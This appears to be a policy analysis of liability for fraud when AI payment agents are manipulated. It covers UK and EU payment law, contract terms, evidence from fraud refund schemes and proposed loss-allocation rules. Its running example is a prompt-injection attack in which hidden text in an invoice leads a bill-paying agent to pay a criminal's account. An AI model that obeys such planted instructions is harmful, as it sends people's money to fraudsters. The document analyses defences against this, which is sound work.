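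UK customers who use a credit card may have a separate claim under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974. The section makes the card company liable alongside the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract on items that cost more than £100 and up to £30,000. This should help someone whose agent buys from a fake shop that never delivers. It is less useful in the invoice case, because the householder had no contract with the criminal and the builder did his work properly.

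### Can the bank claim from a payment initiation service?

Among suppliers of outside agents, a licensed payment initiation service is the easiest for a bank to pursue, because of the right to compensation described earlier. The bank can use that right without a contract with the service, and it can reclaim its related losses as well as the refund. UK and EU rules also require these services to hold insurance or a similar guarantee against such claims, so the bank does not have to rely on the service's own cash reserves.

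The bank has a claim against the service only if the payment was unauthorised. While the householder is asking for a refund, the bank and the service both benefit from arguing that the householder's consent to pay bills covered the £900. If the bank loses that argument and refunds the householder, it must then argue the opposite to recover the money from the service.

The service may also say that somebody else's software made the mistake. In the Papa Johns arrangement, the pizza chain has the agent and TrueLayer provides the payment connection. If a criminal tricked an agent in a similar arrangement, the payment firm could argue that its own part worked because it passed on exactly the order it received. A bank would have a much better claim if one licensed company both read the invoice and started the payment.

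The bank normally lacks this claim in variant B, so if it refunds the £900, it will probably have to bear the loss.

### What do AI companies' terms allow?

A customer who bears the loss usually has a contract with the agent's supplier, whereas the bank usually does not. In the UK, a consumer can claim compensation if a trader provides a service without reasonable care and skill. The trader cannot exclude that duty but can try to limit the compensation, although a court can refuse to enforce an unfair limit. If the householder pays £20 a month and the terms cap claims at a year's fees, the cap is £240. The householder would have to persuade a court to set the cap aside to recover the other £660.

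According to Chargeflow, OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet state that OpenAI is not the merchant and does not decide or fund refunds or chargebacks unless the law requires it, though it may share its records of the purchase. The customer's approval covers only the merchant, items, amount and delivery details shown on the screen, and the wallet must ask again if an important detail changes. This should stop hidden text from changing the order after approval, but hidden text could still mislead the customer beforehand.

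A company that builds an agent on another company's model faces a second set of terms. OpenAI's *Business Terms* cover firms and developers that use its models, while individuals have separate terms. A version from August 2026 excludes liability for indirect and consequential losses, according to the *OpenAI Business Terms* page on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to such documents. Suppose a start-up uses the model in a bill-paying agent and has to compensate the householder £900. OpenAI could argue that this is an indirect loss. The start-up could reply that paying the wrong person is the most direct result of a bill-paying agent's failure. But the start-up would first have to show that OpenAI broke a promise, which would be difficult unless OpenAI had agreed to a specific level of resistance to hidden instructions.

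Banks have more bargaining power than households and start-ups. FBT Gibbons advises them to require AI providers to allow audits of their models and to promise to repay certain losses (an indemnity). It notes that non-bank AI companies generally do not have to meet the model-testing standards that apply to banks. In variant A, an indemnity from the model's supplier could return all £900 to the bank. The bank could not recover the money this way in variant B, where it did not choose the supplier.

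### Negligence and product liability

Someone without a useful contract might sue the supplier for negligence. English courts are reluctant to allow such claims for pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or property damage. They normally require a special relationship, such as one in which the defendant took responsibility for protecting the claimant's finances. A householder who hired a bill-paying service could argue that the supplier took on that responsibility. The bank, which never dealt with the supplier, has a weaker case, as does a householder who sues the developer of the underlying model. Many American states similarly restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss.

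The householder must also show that the supplier was careless. The supplier would say that no model resists every attack, and the tests described earlier support that. The householder would do better to argue that the supplier knew this and still let the model choose new payees without a fixed check or a call to the customer. Uchibeke's results with a list of approved payees would support that argument. The supplier might answer that customers wanted an agent that could pay a new builder without asking them.

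Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in an invoice could well be defective, since people are entitled to expect better from software that handles their money.

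The claim fails because the Directive does not cover this type of loss. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. Its preamble lists pure economic loss among the harms that do not create liability by themselves. The £900 was a debt the bank owed the householder, and the payment reduced that debt without damaging any physical property.

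The householder lost the £900 through the payment, not through damage to a file, and the builder's account number is still intact on the invoice. It would therefore be hard to argue that the agent caused the loss by corrupting data when it replaced that number. If the hidden text had instead made the agent delete the householder's family photographs, the Directive could cover the cost of restoring them. If the fraud caused a recognised psychological illness, the householder might claim for the illness and its consequences, but not for the £900.

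On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would let consumers decide whether a shopping agent must ask before each purchase. Chargeflow notes that the proposal does not determine who pays for a chargeback. The proposal concerns agents that make contracts, so it may not apply to one that pays an existing bill.

### Who is left with the loss?

When these claims fail, the loss stays with whoever bore it under payment law. In variant A, that is most likely the bank, unless its supplier agreed to indemnify it. In variant B, it is whichever side lost the refund dispute. In variant C, it is mainly the two payment providers in the UK and the householder in the US.

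Paying by card can change that result, even after the householder has approved the payment. If a dispute succeeds, the criminal's acquirer, an honest merchant or the card issuer pays the refund. A householder who recovers nothing still owes the builder £900, and so pays £1,800 for £900 of work. The builder would bear part of the loss only in unusual circumstances, for instance if a court held him responsible because his carelessness let the criminal alter the invoice.

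The outside agent's supplier could have prevented the payment, but often pays nothing. A household in England could bring a £900 case in the small claims system without risking having to pay much of the other side's legal costs. The household would still have to explain why the software chose the criminal's account, and an expert report on that could easily cost more than £900.

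## What does experience show about liability rules and banks' care?

Payment agents are too new for anyone to have measured how banks behave when the law makes them pay for an agent's mistakes. The closest evidence comes from fraud against people, where courts, card networks and regulators have shifted losses between banks, shops and customers several times, and researchers have compared the results.

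### Cash machines in Britain and America

In the early 1990s, bank customers in Britain and the United States complained of "phantom withdrawals", cash machine debits they said they had not made. American banks had to refund the money unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud. British banks maintained that their systems could not be at fault, so a customer who complained must be lying, mistaken or the victim of a friend or relative.

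Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, investigated British cash machines in 1992 for *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, interviewing former bank employees and criminals, analysing victims' statements and searching the literature. He found that most frauds exploited blunders in how banks built and ran their systems. The banks' denials made the fraud worse, because dishonest staff knew they were unlikely to be caught and banks that kept no central record of complaints could not see patterns in them.

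British banks used special hardware to protect PINs, while most American banks made do with software, according to Anderson's *Liability and Computer Security*. He concluded that the British banks wanted the hardware mainly so they could cite it when fighting customers' claims. In one case, a police constable came home from holiday, found six withdrawals totalling £460 that he did not recognise, and complained. His bank had him prosecuted for attempted deception, although it had not properly investigated his withdrawals or any of the 150 to 200 other disputed withdrawals. The court convicted him, but he later won an appeal.

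In a later paper, *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson wrote that American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. He added Norway and the Netherlands to the countries where customers had to prove the bank wrong and banks grew careless. This carelessness is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

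The comparison is suggestive but weak evidence, because it covers only Britain and America, which also differed in their banks, criminals and cash machine networks. Anderson gives no matched figures for fraud losses, and he was advising customers who were suing the banks. In *Security Economics*, he recalls that the low American spending puzzled him until the economist Hal Varian suggested moral hazard, so the explanation came after the observation.

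His evidence on false claims is more concrete. British bankers predicted a huge number of them if banks had to refund everyone who complained. In the US, where banks did have to give such refunds, dishonest claims cost the average bank an estimated $15,000 a year.

### Chip cards

Card issuers used to bear most losses from counterfeit cards used in shops, so shops had little reason to buy terminals that could read chips. The card networks therefore introduced a liability shift, under which the shop's side would bear the loss from a counterfeit if the customer's card had a chip and the shop could not read it. The shift took effect in the UK in 2005 and in the US in October 2015.

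*Chip-and-PIN* (King, 2012) reports that UK losses from counterfeit cards fell by 63% between 2004 and 2010, and losses from lost or stolen cards by 61%. But criminals moved to payments that the chip did not protect. Fraud on online, telephone and mail-order purchases grew from 30% to 62% of all fraud on UK cards, and criminals also used copied cards in countries that still relied on magnetic stripes. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) reports that total losses rose from £365 million in 2010 to £566 million in 2017. Spending grew too, so the loss per £10,000 spent fell only slightly, from £7.40 to £7.00.

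In Australia, counterfeit fraud rose at first. The networks shifted liability in shops in 2013 and 2014, but cash machines did not have to read chips until the end of 2016, and criminals used counterfeit cards at the machines in the meantime.

These figures don't show the effect of liability alone, because UK shops got chips, PINs and the new liability rule at about the same time. The technology probably accounted for much of the change. French banks had put chips on all their cards by 1992, and France's fraud rate fell from 0.27% of card spending in 1987 to 0.03% in 1995.

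*The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) compared card disputes from a year before the American liability shift with those from the year after. Shops' fraud losses on in-store payments without a PIN rose sixfold as a share of sales. Payments by magnetic stripe cost shops more than $9 per $10,000 of sales, while payments by chip cost them about two cents. Disputes also rose at petrol stations, which the shift did not yet cover, so part of the increase had another cause. The data came from the firms that process shops' payments, and they measure how much of the loss issuers passed to shops, but not whether there was less fraud overall.

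Fumiko Hayashi later tracked debit card fraud up to 2021 in a briefing for the Kansas City Fed, a regional part of the US central bank. Shops had responded, and the share of in-store debit payments made by chip rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. Yet counterfeit fraud on networks such as Visa and Mastercard barely changed, from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-store payments in 2015 to $9.10 in 2021. On the debit networks that usually require a PIN, it fell from $3.20 to $1.70.

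By 2021, shops on the Visa-type networks were losing $7.90 per $10,000 to in-store fraud of all kinds, issuers $4.30 and cardholders $2.50. Cardholders' losses had grown although the rules protecting them had not changed. Hayashi suggests that customers may have become more careless or banks stricter about refunds, but the data do not show which. The exact figures are uncertain because she had to estimate how much of the spending took place in shops. Even so, moving the loss to shops clearly did not by itself reduce this type of fraud.

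### UK scam refunds before and after October 2024

The UK has also changed who bears the loss from APP fraud, which cost consumers £460 million in 2023. By then, many large banks had joined a 2019 voluntary refund code, which a compulsory scheme replaced in October 2024. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics, examines whether the compulsory scheme worked.

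Members of the code refunded 68% of their customers' scam losses in 2023, and other firms 17%. Losses were also almost four times lower on transactions that the code covered. That fits the theory that banks take more care when they have to pay. But firms chose whether to join, and those with good fraud controls risked less by joining. The 17% leaves out TSB, which stayed outside the code but had its own refund guarantee, and including it raises the figure to 48%.

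In October 2023, the Payment Systems Regulator also began publishing how individual firms performed. Its latest comparison, from February 2026, covers the 14 largest banking groups and 11 smaller firms that received a disproportionate amount of stolen money. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026) reports that before refunds became compulsory, victims got back 60% of the money they lost, and the amount depended heavily on their bank. Publishing this data seems to have changed little. Payment providers told Frontier that they used it mainly to compare themselves with rivals, and Frontier found no clear evidence that customers left the banks that did badly.

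Refund rates from different sources look contradictory because each source divides by a different total.

| Source and period | Share of losses refunded | Losses counted |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics, April 2023 to September 2024 | 54% | All confirmed APP fraud reported by the firms studied |
| Frontier Economics, January to September 2025 | 65% | The same, for payments since October 2024 |
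| UK Finance, the banks' trade association, 2025 | 64% | APP fraud against personal customers |
| Payment Systems Regulator, October 2024 to March 2026 | 88% | Only claims that banks accept as covered by the scheme |

If victims get back 88% of covered losses and 65% of all losses, about a quarter of the money lost is outside the scheme. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and banks sometimes refund losses they do not have to.

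In the scheme's first 18 months, banks refunded £316 million, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were eligible for a refund, and banks closed 82% within five business days. The regulator relies on reports from the victims' banks and has no data from the receiving side to check them against. Its figures also exclude transfers between two accounts at the same firm.

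#### Did fraud fall?

Frontier collected data from 23 payment providers that handle 95% of Faster Payments, and interviewed banks, consumer groups and others. It compared scams from April to December 2023 with those from the scheme's first year, adjusting for the summer peak. Losses were about 21% lower in the scheme's first year, equivalent to £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, but rose again in the spring and summer of 2025.

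UK Finance, by contrast, reported an increase in scam claims in 2025. Both findings can be right, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim and Frontier counts it when the customer pays. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims banks closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the scheme. Because of this delay, nobody yet knows whether investment scams have fallen, since Frontier included only losses that victims reported within six months.

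### How banks responded

Frontier asked the 23 providers what they had changed since April 2023. For outgoing payments, most had improved their monitoring, and many had added targeted warnings, specialist staff and tighter payment controls. In risky cases, the specialists phoned customers to persuade them they were being deceived, which the industry calls "breaking the spell".

One firm outside the old code said the new liability had prompted a review led by its chief executive. It built new detection models, began delaying risky payments, and watched incoming payments more closely. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

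Receiving banks had the biggest new incentive, since they had generally paid nothing before and now owed half of each refund. They bought tools to identify mule accounts, which criminals use to receive and move stolen money. Some also delayed payments or froze suspicious accounts. But money is hard to retrieve once it has arrived, and the victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims.

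Some of this care meant delays and extra questions for honest customers. Frontier found that these mainly affected riskier payments, such as transfers abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and potentially vulnerable customers. Some people in the industry feared that firms would stop serving higher-risk customers altogether. Frontier found no clear evidence of serious harm, but it could not estimate the cost of the difficulty some people may have in getting banking services.

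### How much did the scheme cause?

All firms came under the scheme on the same day, so there is no unaffected group of UK banks to compare with. Frontier instead compares how much fraud fell at different firms. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by between 52% and 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. This is what the theory predicts, because the firms receiving the most fraud had more to lose.

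That pattern could have other causes. A firm with an exceptionally bad year often has a more normal one next, whatever the law does, and a firm with weak controls has more easy improvements to make. The interviews give more support to the claim that the refund rule had an effect. Firms outside the code described the rule as a main reason for new spending, while members of the code said it had sped up work they were already planning. One member said it would not have made major changes to its mule controls at that time without the rule.

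According to a presentation by Frontier Economics, the study did not cover two other changes, the wider use of name checks and a law allowing banks to delay suspicious payments for longer. The largest banks had adopted name checks years earlier, so their later spread probably explains little of the fall in losses. The delay law is harder to rule out as a cause because it took effect in the same month as the scheme. Losses had also begun to fall before October 2024, perhaps because banks were preparing for the new rules.

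David Crawford of Pay.UK, in *PSR’s evaluation of APP fraud reimbursement* (2026), attributes the £73 million fall to work across the payments industry, with the refund requirement as one measure among several. That is a fair reading. The scheme probably caused a good part of the fall, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

Some fraud may have moved to other kinds of payment. Personal customers' reported losses on international scam payments, which the scheme does not cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the scheme began.

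This movement could cancel most of the benefit. Frontier estimates that the policies cost payment providers £44 million to £56 million a year, excluding refunds. Subtracting that from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. If scams that take longer to come to light fell at the same rate, the benefit would rise by £18 million. If the scheme caused all the growth in international scams, the benefit would fall by £39 million. With both adjustments, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier still thinks the scheme is worthwhile, because fraud would probably have grown without it.

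### Do refunded customers grow careless?

Banks have long objected that customers who expect a refund will stop taking care, or will invent scams. The regulator responds with figures showing that banks rejected 3% of claims in the first 18 months because the customer had not taken enough care, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026.

This is weak evidence, because it measures how often banks refuse refunds rather than how customers behave. Since a bank must prove gross negligence to refuse, a fairly careless customer can still get a refund. Banks told Frontier that the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been imprudent. Differences in customers' behaviour are also unlikely to explain why one firm rejected more than a quarter of claims on this ground and others rejected none.

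The number of scams is a better guide to whether refunds make people careless. If they did, more people should fall for scams, but the monthly number fell after the scheme began. The rise in 2025 was mostly in low-value scams, such as payments for goods that never arrive. Carelessness might explain that rise, but the excess of up to £100 leaves customers with the smallest refunds on these losses. Frontier also found signs that criminals were asking for several small payments instead of one large one.

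The objection that refunds make customers careless has not yet been fully tested. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme, so most could not have been relying on a refund. They could become more careless as awareness grows. Invented claims look rare, with banks rejecting 0.5% of claims by value on that ground, but some banks suspect more than they can prove.

The banks have a stronger case on who should pay. Scams that start on online platforms make up 69% of cases and 30% of losses, and those that start with phone calls or texts make up a further 12% and 31%, yet platforms and phone companies do not contribute to the refunds. The burden is also uneven across firms. Total refunds hardly changed, because banks refunded a larger share of a smaller loss, but one firm's refunds rose by an amount equal to 2.6% of its revenue.

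Consumer groups can reply that the rules work but too many victims still miss out. Ramsey, in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, written for the consumer group Which?, credits compulsory refunds with helping to cut losses. But individual firms refunded between 21% and 94% of scam losses, a range partly due to differences in how they record scams. Firms outside the old code deducted an excess in 93% of cases, compared with 53% for its members. At four firms outside the code, complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service equalled 4% to 13% of claims, against 1% to 2% at most others. The 13-month deadline may also shut out many victims of investment scams, if they do take 18 months on average to come forward.

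### What carries over to payment agents?

The argument about careless customers mostly doesn't apply to variant A of the invoice case, because the householder never saw the payment. Customers can still be careless earlier, by choosing a poor agent or giving it too much freedom. The UK data don't cover this kind of carelessness, because the scam victims in them approved their own payments.

The evidence about receiving banks applies almost unchanged when an AI agent is tricked. A criminal who tricks software needs an account to receive the money, as does one who tricks a person, so the same checks on mule accounts should catch both. Making receiving banks pay half of the refund seems to have improved those checks, but they have to pay only if the scheme covers the payment.

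A bank's phone call to the customer may work better when an agent has been tricked than when the customer has. Barclays' calls to Mrs Philipp failed because she believed the criminals' story. The householder whose agent was tricked has no such belief and would probably say at once that the account was unfamiliar. On-screen warnings may work less well, because an outside agent can dismiss them.

A greater worry is that fraud may move to payments that refund rules don't cover. Criminals needed time to persuade people to send money abroad or buy cryptocurrency. If an agent can make those payments itself, a criminal may only have to change the hidden text that tricks it. Refund rules that cover only UK transfers could therefore lose more of their effect with agents than they have with people.

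In the cash machine cases, banks that could blame their customers bought equipment that helped them win disputes. A bank that can treat everything an agent does as the customer's own act has a similar reason to invest in signed permissions and login records, and less reason to invest in checking the payee. Citi's new terms for outside agents come close to the position British banks took in 1992. American banks had to refund disputed withdrawals at the time and still found it worthwhile to run cash machines.

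## Which allocation of losses would lead banks to deploy agents safely?

Lawyers and economists often say that whoever can prevent an accidental loss most cheaply should bear it. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If a firm could stop a £900 fraud by spending 50p but somebody else bears the £900, the firm saves money by doing nothing. Under the test, a fraud isn't worth preventing if the precautions would cost more than the fraud itself. Blame plays no part in the test, which is one reason not to treat its answer as final.

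Who bears the loss would matter less if the parties could bargain easily. A bank could pay an agent's supplier to check new payees, and both would gain. That can happen in variant A of the invoice case, where the bank has a contract with whoever supplies its AI model. In variant B, the bank and the outside agent's supplier have usually never dealt with each other. Even where contracts exist, they may not settle who is responsible. Ashfords warns that each firm in the chain may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary, leaving the customer with nobody who accepts responsibility.

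### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

Suppose customers spent one minute checking each of a million agent payments. That would take about 16,700 hours, worth £200,000 at £12 an hour. If 100 of the payments were frauds of £900, perfect checking would save only £90,000, and having to check every payment would remove most of the reason for having an agent. But if only 2% of the payments went to new payees, checking just those would take £4,000 worth of time. Customers can therefore check payments cheaply if someone tells them which ones to look at, and only the bank or the agent's supplier can do that.

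The customer's bank is well placed to pick out those payments because it knows whom the customer has paid before and receives the result of the payee-name check. In the UK, it can also hold a payment for up to 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a scam and needs time to contact the customer. However, PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that the bank may not see what the customer authorised. The bank's usual warning signs may also work less well. Freshfields notes that many fraud systems raise an alert when payment requests arrive in quick succession, and an agent correctly paying a month's bills could easily produce that pattern.

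The agent's supplier can protect many banks' customers at once. If ten banks each handled a million payments from the same outside agent, ten separate controls at £50,000 each would cost £500,000, while one control in the agent itself might cost £50,000. For variant B, that makes the supplier the strongest candidate to bear the loss. However, a start-up that would go bankrupt after 20 claims has little financial reason to prevent the twenty-first. It can also be hard to identify the right supplier, because a flaw in one agent can spread errors through others and hide where the fault began (UK Finance, 2025). UK Finance wants policymakers to consider the responsibility of technology companies. Its members would pay less if those companies bore more of the losses, but the test supports its position for outside agents.

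The receiving bank can see that a three-week-old account has started to receive £900 payments from strangers, though it cannot see the invoice or the agent. It is also the only firm that can stop the criminal from withdrawing the money.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 100 of the agent payments a bank handles each year are frauds of £900 each. A control that costs £50,000 a year would stop 80 of them, preventing £72,000 in losses. The control would save £22,000 overall, so the bank ought to buy it. Whether it does depends on how much of the £72,000 it would otherwise have paid.

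| What the bank bears on each £900 fraud | What the control saves the bank | Does the bank gain by spending £50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it: £900 | £72,000 | Yes, by £22,000 |
| Half: £450 | £36,000 | No, it loses £14,000 |
| Half of what remains after the victim bears a £100 excess: £400 | £32,000 | No, it loses £18,000 |
| Nothing | £0 | No, it loses £50,000 |

The bank buys the control only if it actually pays at least 69% of the losses. The share it pays can be much lower than the share the law assigns to it. If the law makes the bank liable for everything but only 60% of victims claim and win, the control saves the bank £43,200, which is too little for the bank to buy it. A prompt refund with the burden of proof on the bank therefore encourages more care than an equally generous right that customers have to enforce in court.

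Scale also matters because the control costs £50,000 however many payments the bank handles. At the same rate of fraud, a bank that bears the whole loss buys the control once it handles about 700,000 agent payments a year, and one that bears half does so at about 1.4 million. Large banks might reach either figure quickly. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), an FCA review of AI in retail finance, reports that the Chinese payment service Alipay processed 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week in February. A small bank might never reach the threshold on its own and would do better to share a control with others.

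### What a split gains

If the customer's bank bears the whole loss, the receiving bank has no direct financial reason to prevent fraud. Suppose the receiving banks could together spend £20,000 on monitoring new accounts and so stop 60 of the 100 frauds, preventing £54,000 of losses. Under an equal split, ignoring the excess, the receiving banks save £27,000, so they pay for the monitoring, but the customer's bank still does not pay for its own control.

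| Rule | Control bought | Frauds that succeed | Fraud losses plus cost of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer bears everything | None | 100 | £90,000 |
| Customer's bank bears everything | The customer's bank's | 20 | £68,000 |
| Equal split | The receiving banks' | 40 | £56,000 |

The split gives the lowest total cost here, although more frauds succeed than when the customer's bank pays for everything. But this result depends on how well the receiving banks' control works. If it stopped only 30 frauds, it would save them £13,500 under the split, less than its £20,000 cost, so they would not buy it. Neither side would then buy a control, and the total cost would return to £90,000. A split works well when at least one side has a cheap and effective control, and badly when each side needs nearly the whole saving to justify its spending.

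The UK data in the previous section fit the first case better, since receiving banks improved their checks after they began to pay half. But those data cover fraud against people, whereas in variant A the customer's bank also designs the agent, so it may have far better controls available than a bank whose customer has been deceived over the phone.

### What the example leaves out

Fraud costs a bank more than refunds. Staff handle complaints, some customers leave, and newspapers report the worst cases. In the example, a bank that bears half the loss would save £14,000 less in refunds than the control costs. The control prevents 80 frauds, so the bank would buy it if each fraud also cost £175 in these other ways. If the bank bore none of the loss, those other costs would have to reach £625 per fraud. Competition can have a similar effect. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, American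 card networks promised customers zero liability for unauthorised payments, more than the law requires, because they wanted people to use cards. A bank that wants customers to try its own agent might make the same promise.

Loss allocation also affects how careful customers are. A customer who is sure of a refund might turn off a payee check or choose a badly made agent. A bank can keep customers from turning off the check in its own agent. For outside agents, a rule could apply the excess only to customers who disabled a safeguard after a clear explanation. Leaving the whole loss with customers would encourage care only if they knew about it, and many do not. Research for the Mills review found that about 26% of UK consumers trusted general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, although few realised they would have no formal route to compensation.

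The largest omission from this analysis is that a bank can refuse to offer its own agent or to accept outside ones. With the control in place, a bank that bears every loss pays £68,000 a year, or 6.8p per payment. If its own agent earns the bank more than that through fees or customer loyalty, the bank will offer it. An outside agent may earn the bank nothing, so even 1p of expected loss is a reason to turn it away. Full liability can therefore lead banks to offer safe agents of their own (variant A) but block outside agents (variant B).

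Uncertainty about who bears a loss can have the same result. Mills predicts that a regulated firm unable to allocate a loss caused by someone else's agent will seek its own confirmation from the customer at every step. In the example, those confirmations take £200,000 worth of customers' time to prevent at most £90,000 of fraud, but they appeal to the bank because the customers supply the time.

### How American banks behaved

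The conduct of the big American banks in 2026 partly fits this account. Some blocked outside agents or asked for human approval, as Mills predicts, and several then changed their contracts to put the losses on customers. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, urged customers in October to understand the risks of a "liability transfer", according to RUSI.

If those contracts were certain to hold, the banks would bear nothing and fraud losses would give them no reason to keep agents out. They may have kept restricting agents because they doubted the terms would survive in court, or because a customer who loses $900 blames the bank regardless of the contract. Banks also want to keep deposits. Suppose outside agents persuaded 10,000 customers to move £5,000 each to a higher-interest account elsewhere. If the bank had been earning two percentage points on that £50 million, it would lose £1 million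 a year, roughly 15 times the £68,000 that fraud and controls cost in the example. Similar money is at stake in the UK, where Mills counts £300 billion in low-interest accounts.

The banks' public statements cannot show which motive mattered most, since a bank worried about deposits would also talk about security. Their future choices about which agents to admit could be better evidence. A bank concerned mainly about fraud should be willing to admit agents that can pay only verified suppliers. A bank concerned mainly about deposits might admit those too, but it would resist agents that can move savings between the customer's own accounts, even though such transfers offer criminals little opportunity.

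A refund rule cannot make banks open their accounts to rivals. If a government wants outside agents to compete, it also needs to create a right of access to accounts, like the one open banking firms have in the UK, and to make someone other than the bank bear the losses that the agent's supplier could have prevented.

### What the UK government and the FCA plan

In Question 15 of its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, the Treasury asks for views on changing the payment rules for agents but does not propose a particular division of losses, so there is little to apply the least-cost test to yet. Under the Treasury's proposals, Parliament may keep provisions that establish key consumer rights, while the FCA takes over more of the technical detail. Ministers would make the changes through secondary legislation, which is quicker than an Act of Parliament.

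Critics can fairly object that this separates the authentication rules from the refund rules, which depend on each other. If the FCA relaxed authentication to make agents more convenient but left the refund rules as they were, banks would bear more fraud losses because of a weaker check they had not chosen. The Treasury would answer that detailed rules in legislation go out of date, as the present ones have. Both concerns could be met if the FCA had to decide, each time it allowed a weaker check, who would bear the losses from fraud that the old check would have stopped.

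The FCA has moved gradually. In March it undertook to consider whether agentic payments needed new regulation, which Payment Expert (2026) describes as a step beyond its usual practice of applying existing frameworks. In July, Mills recommended that it lead work on a trusted framework for agents, with minimum conditions for a customer's mandate: its scope, its limits and how the customer can revoke it. He set out four ways to do this:

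- a protocol that firms would follow when they build agents
- standards developed through open finance, the planned extension of open banking to savings, insurance and other products
- an international protocol
- a protocol shared with regulators of other industries

Mills preferred the open finance route but acknowledged that it may develop more slowly than the agents. He suggested that the FCA could also work on its own protocol at the same time or beforehand. That seems wise for payments, because criminals could exploit agents before standards for pensions and insurance are ready.

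By late November the FCA had published two sets of advice. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the main message of one for firms is that agents need clear limits. According to Albu, the other, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), tells firms to consider whether they should accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on. A regulated firm also remains responsible for an AI system it buys from a supplier. This matches the least-cost test in variant A, since a bank that cannot blame its supplier has a reason to choose a good one.

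In variant B, the advice could encourage cautious banks to block outside agents because the liabilities are unknown, and customers may then use those agents anyway by sharing their passwords. The FCA can reply that banks can rarely refuse licensed open banking firms, so its advice should push agents towards that route, but this holds only if the suppliers obtain licences. The FCA's planned policy sprint on agents, an event for firms, policymakers and technology companies, would be a sensible place to deal with the problem.

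### Staged authorisation

Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* suggests splitting authorisation into two stages. The first establishes whether the customer authorised the agent to act, and within what limits. The second establishes whether each payment fell within those limits. If a payment did not, the "AI deployer" may have to take some responsibility.

Making the deployer pay works well in variant A, where the payment to the criminal fell outside the householder's permission and the bank deployed the agent. In variant B, the deployer could be the company that supplies the agent or the householder who chose to use it. Pinsent Masons does not settle which, and the two answers create opposite incentives. The least-cost test favours making the supplier pay.

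Another problem is that a mandate may specify only a sum of money. Pinsent Masons gives the example of a customer who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month. If hidden text makes that agent send £90 to a criminal, the payment passes both stages. The remedy is to regulate what a mandate must contain, as Mills suggests, and to require it to identify payees as well as amounts.

To enforce the mandate, the bank would also need to see it, as it could under the Treasury's proposal for open banking mandates. Otherwise, the bank could have to pay for breaches of limits it never knew about. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records a broader version of this problem, which is that responsibility could follow control, with separate duties for whoever runs the wallet and whoever holds the mandate, but nobody has worked out how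 to separate those duties.

### A default rule for new payees

Lawmakers could base a default rule on RUSI's distinction between paying existing suppliers and choosing new ones. A general permission to pay bills would cover only accounts that the customer has already paid or individually approved. A payment to any other account would be unauthorised, and the bank would refund it.

This rule does well on the least-cost test. The bank can tell from its own records that the payee is new, so it does not need to see the mandate or know that an agent is involved. Its cheapest response is to ask the customer, which takes £4,000 worth of time in the earlier example.

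People who want fully automatic payments would object that the agent stops whenever they hire a new builder, though this happens only once per payee. A more serious problem is that they might approve requests without reading them, because an account number means little to most people, as variant C shows. The bank should therefore send the request, with the result of the name check, to a device or channel that the agent cannot control. Some customers will still approve a criminal's account, and in the UK they would normally have a claim under the reimbursement scheme.

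### Extending the UK reimbursement scheme

Pinsent Masons also expects that the UK scheme will need to cover agents that criminals manipulate through prompt injection or deceptive product listings. Covering them would close the gap where neither existing refund applies, give the receiving bank a reason to act, and return at least £800 of the £900 to the customer.

However, the extension could weaken the bank's incentive in variant A, where it probably now has to refund the whole £900. If the scheme covered every manipulated agent, the bank could pass half the refund to the receiving bank, and in the example it would stop buying its control. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring the customer's bank to repay any unauthorised payment in full, and applying the scheme only to payments that this rule doesn't cover. They could still let the customer's bank recover part of the cost from a receiving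 bank that ignored obvious warning signs.

An extension would also leave out the agent's supplier. Pinsent Masons raises the possibility that the developer should bear primary responsibility if the weakness was in the agent's software. The Payments Association's *The new origin of APP fraud* (2026) similarly argues that the digital platforms through which scams reach people should share accountability. AI suppliers can object, as they would to a negligence claim, that no model resists every attack. A narrower rule would address this objection by making the supplier pay only if it let the model choose a new payee without a fixed check.

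### What American bankers discussed

The Consumer Bankers Association's symposium produced a list of options, most of which leave open who should pay. Some participants wanted to wait, because early rules might lock in answers to questions that nobody yet understands. The association notes that customers could suffer serious harm, with little recourse, before any law is in place. Waiting also does poorly under the least-cost test, because in variant B American customers probably bear the loss now, and they are the least able to prevent it.

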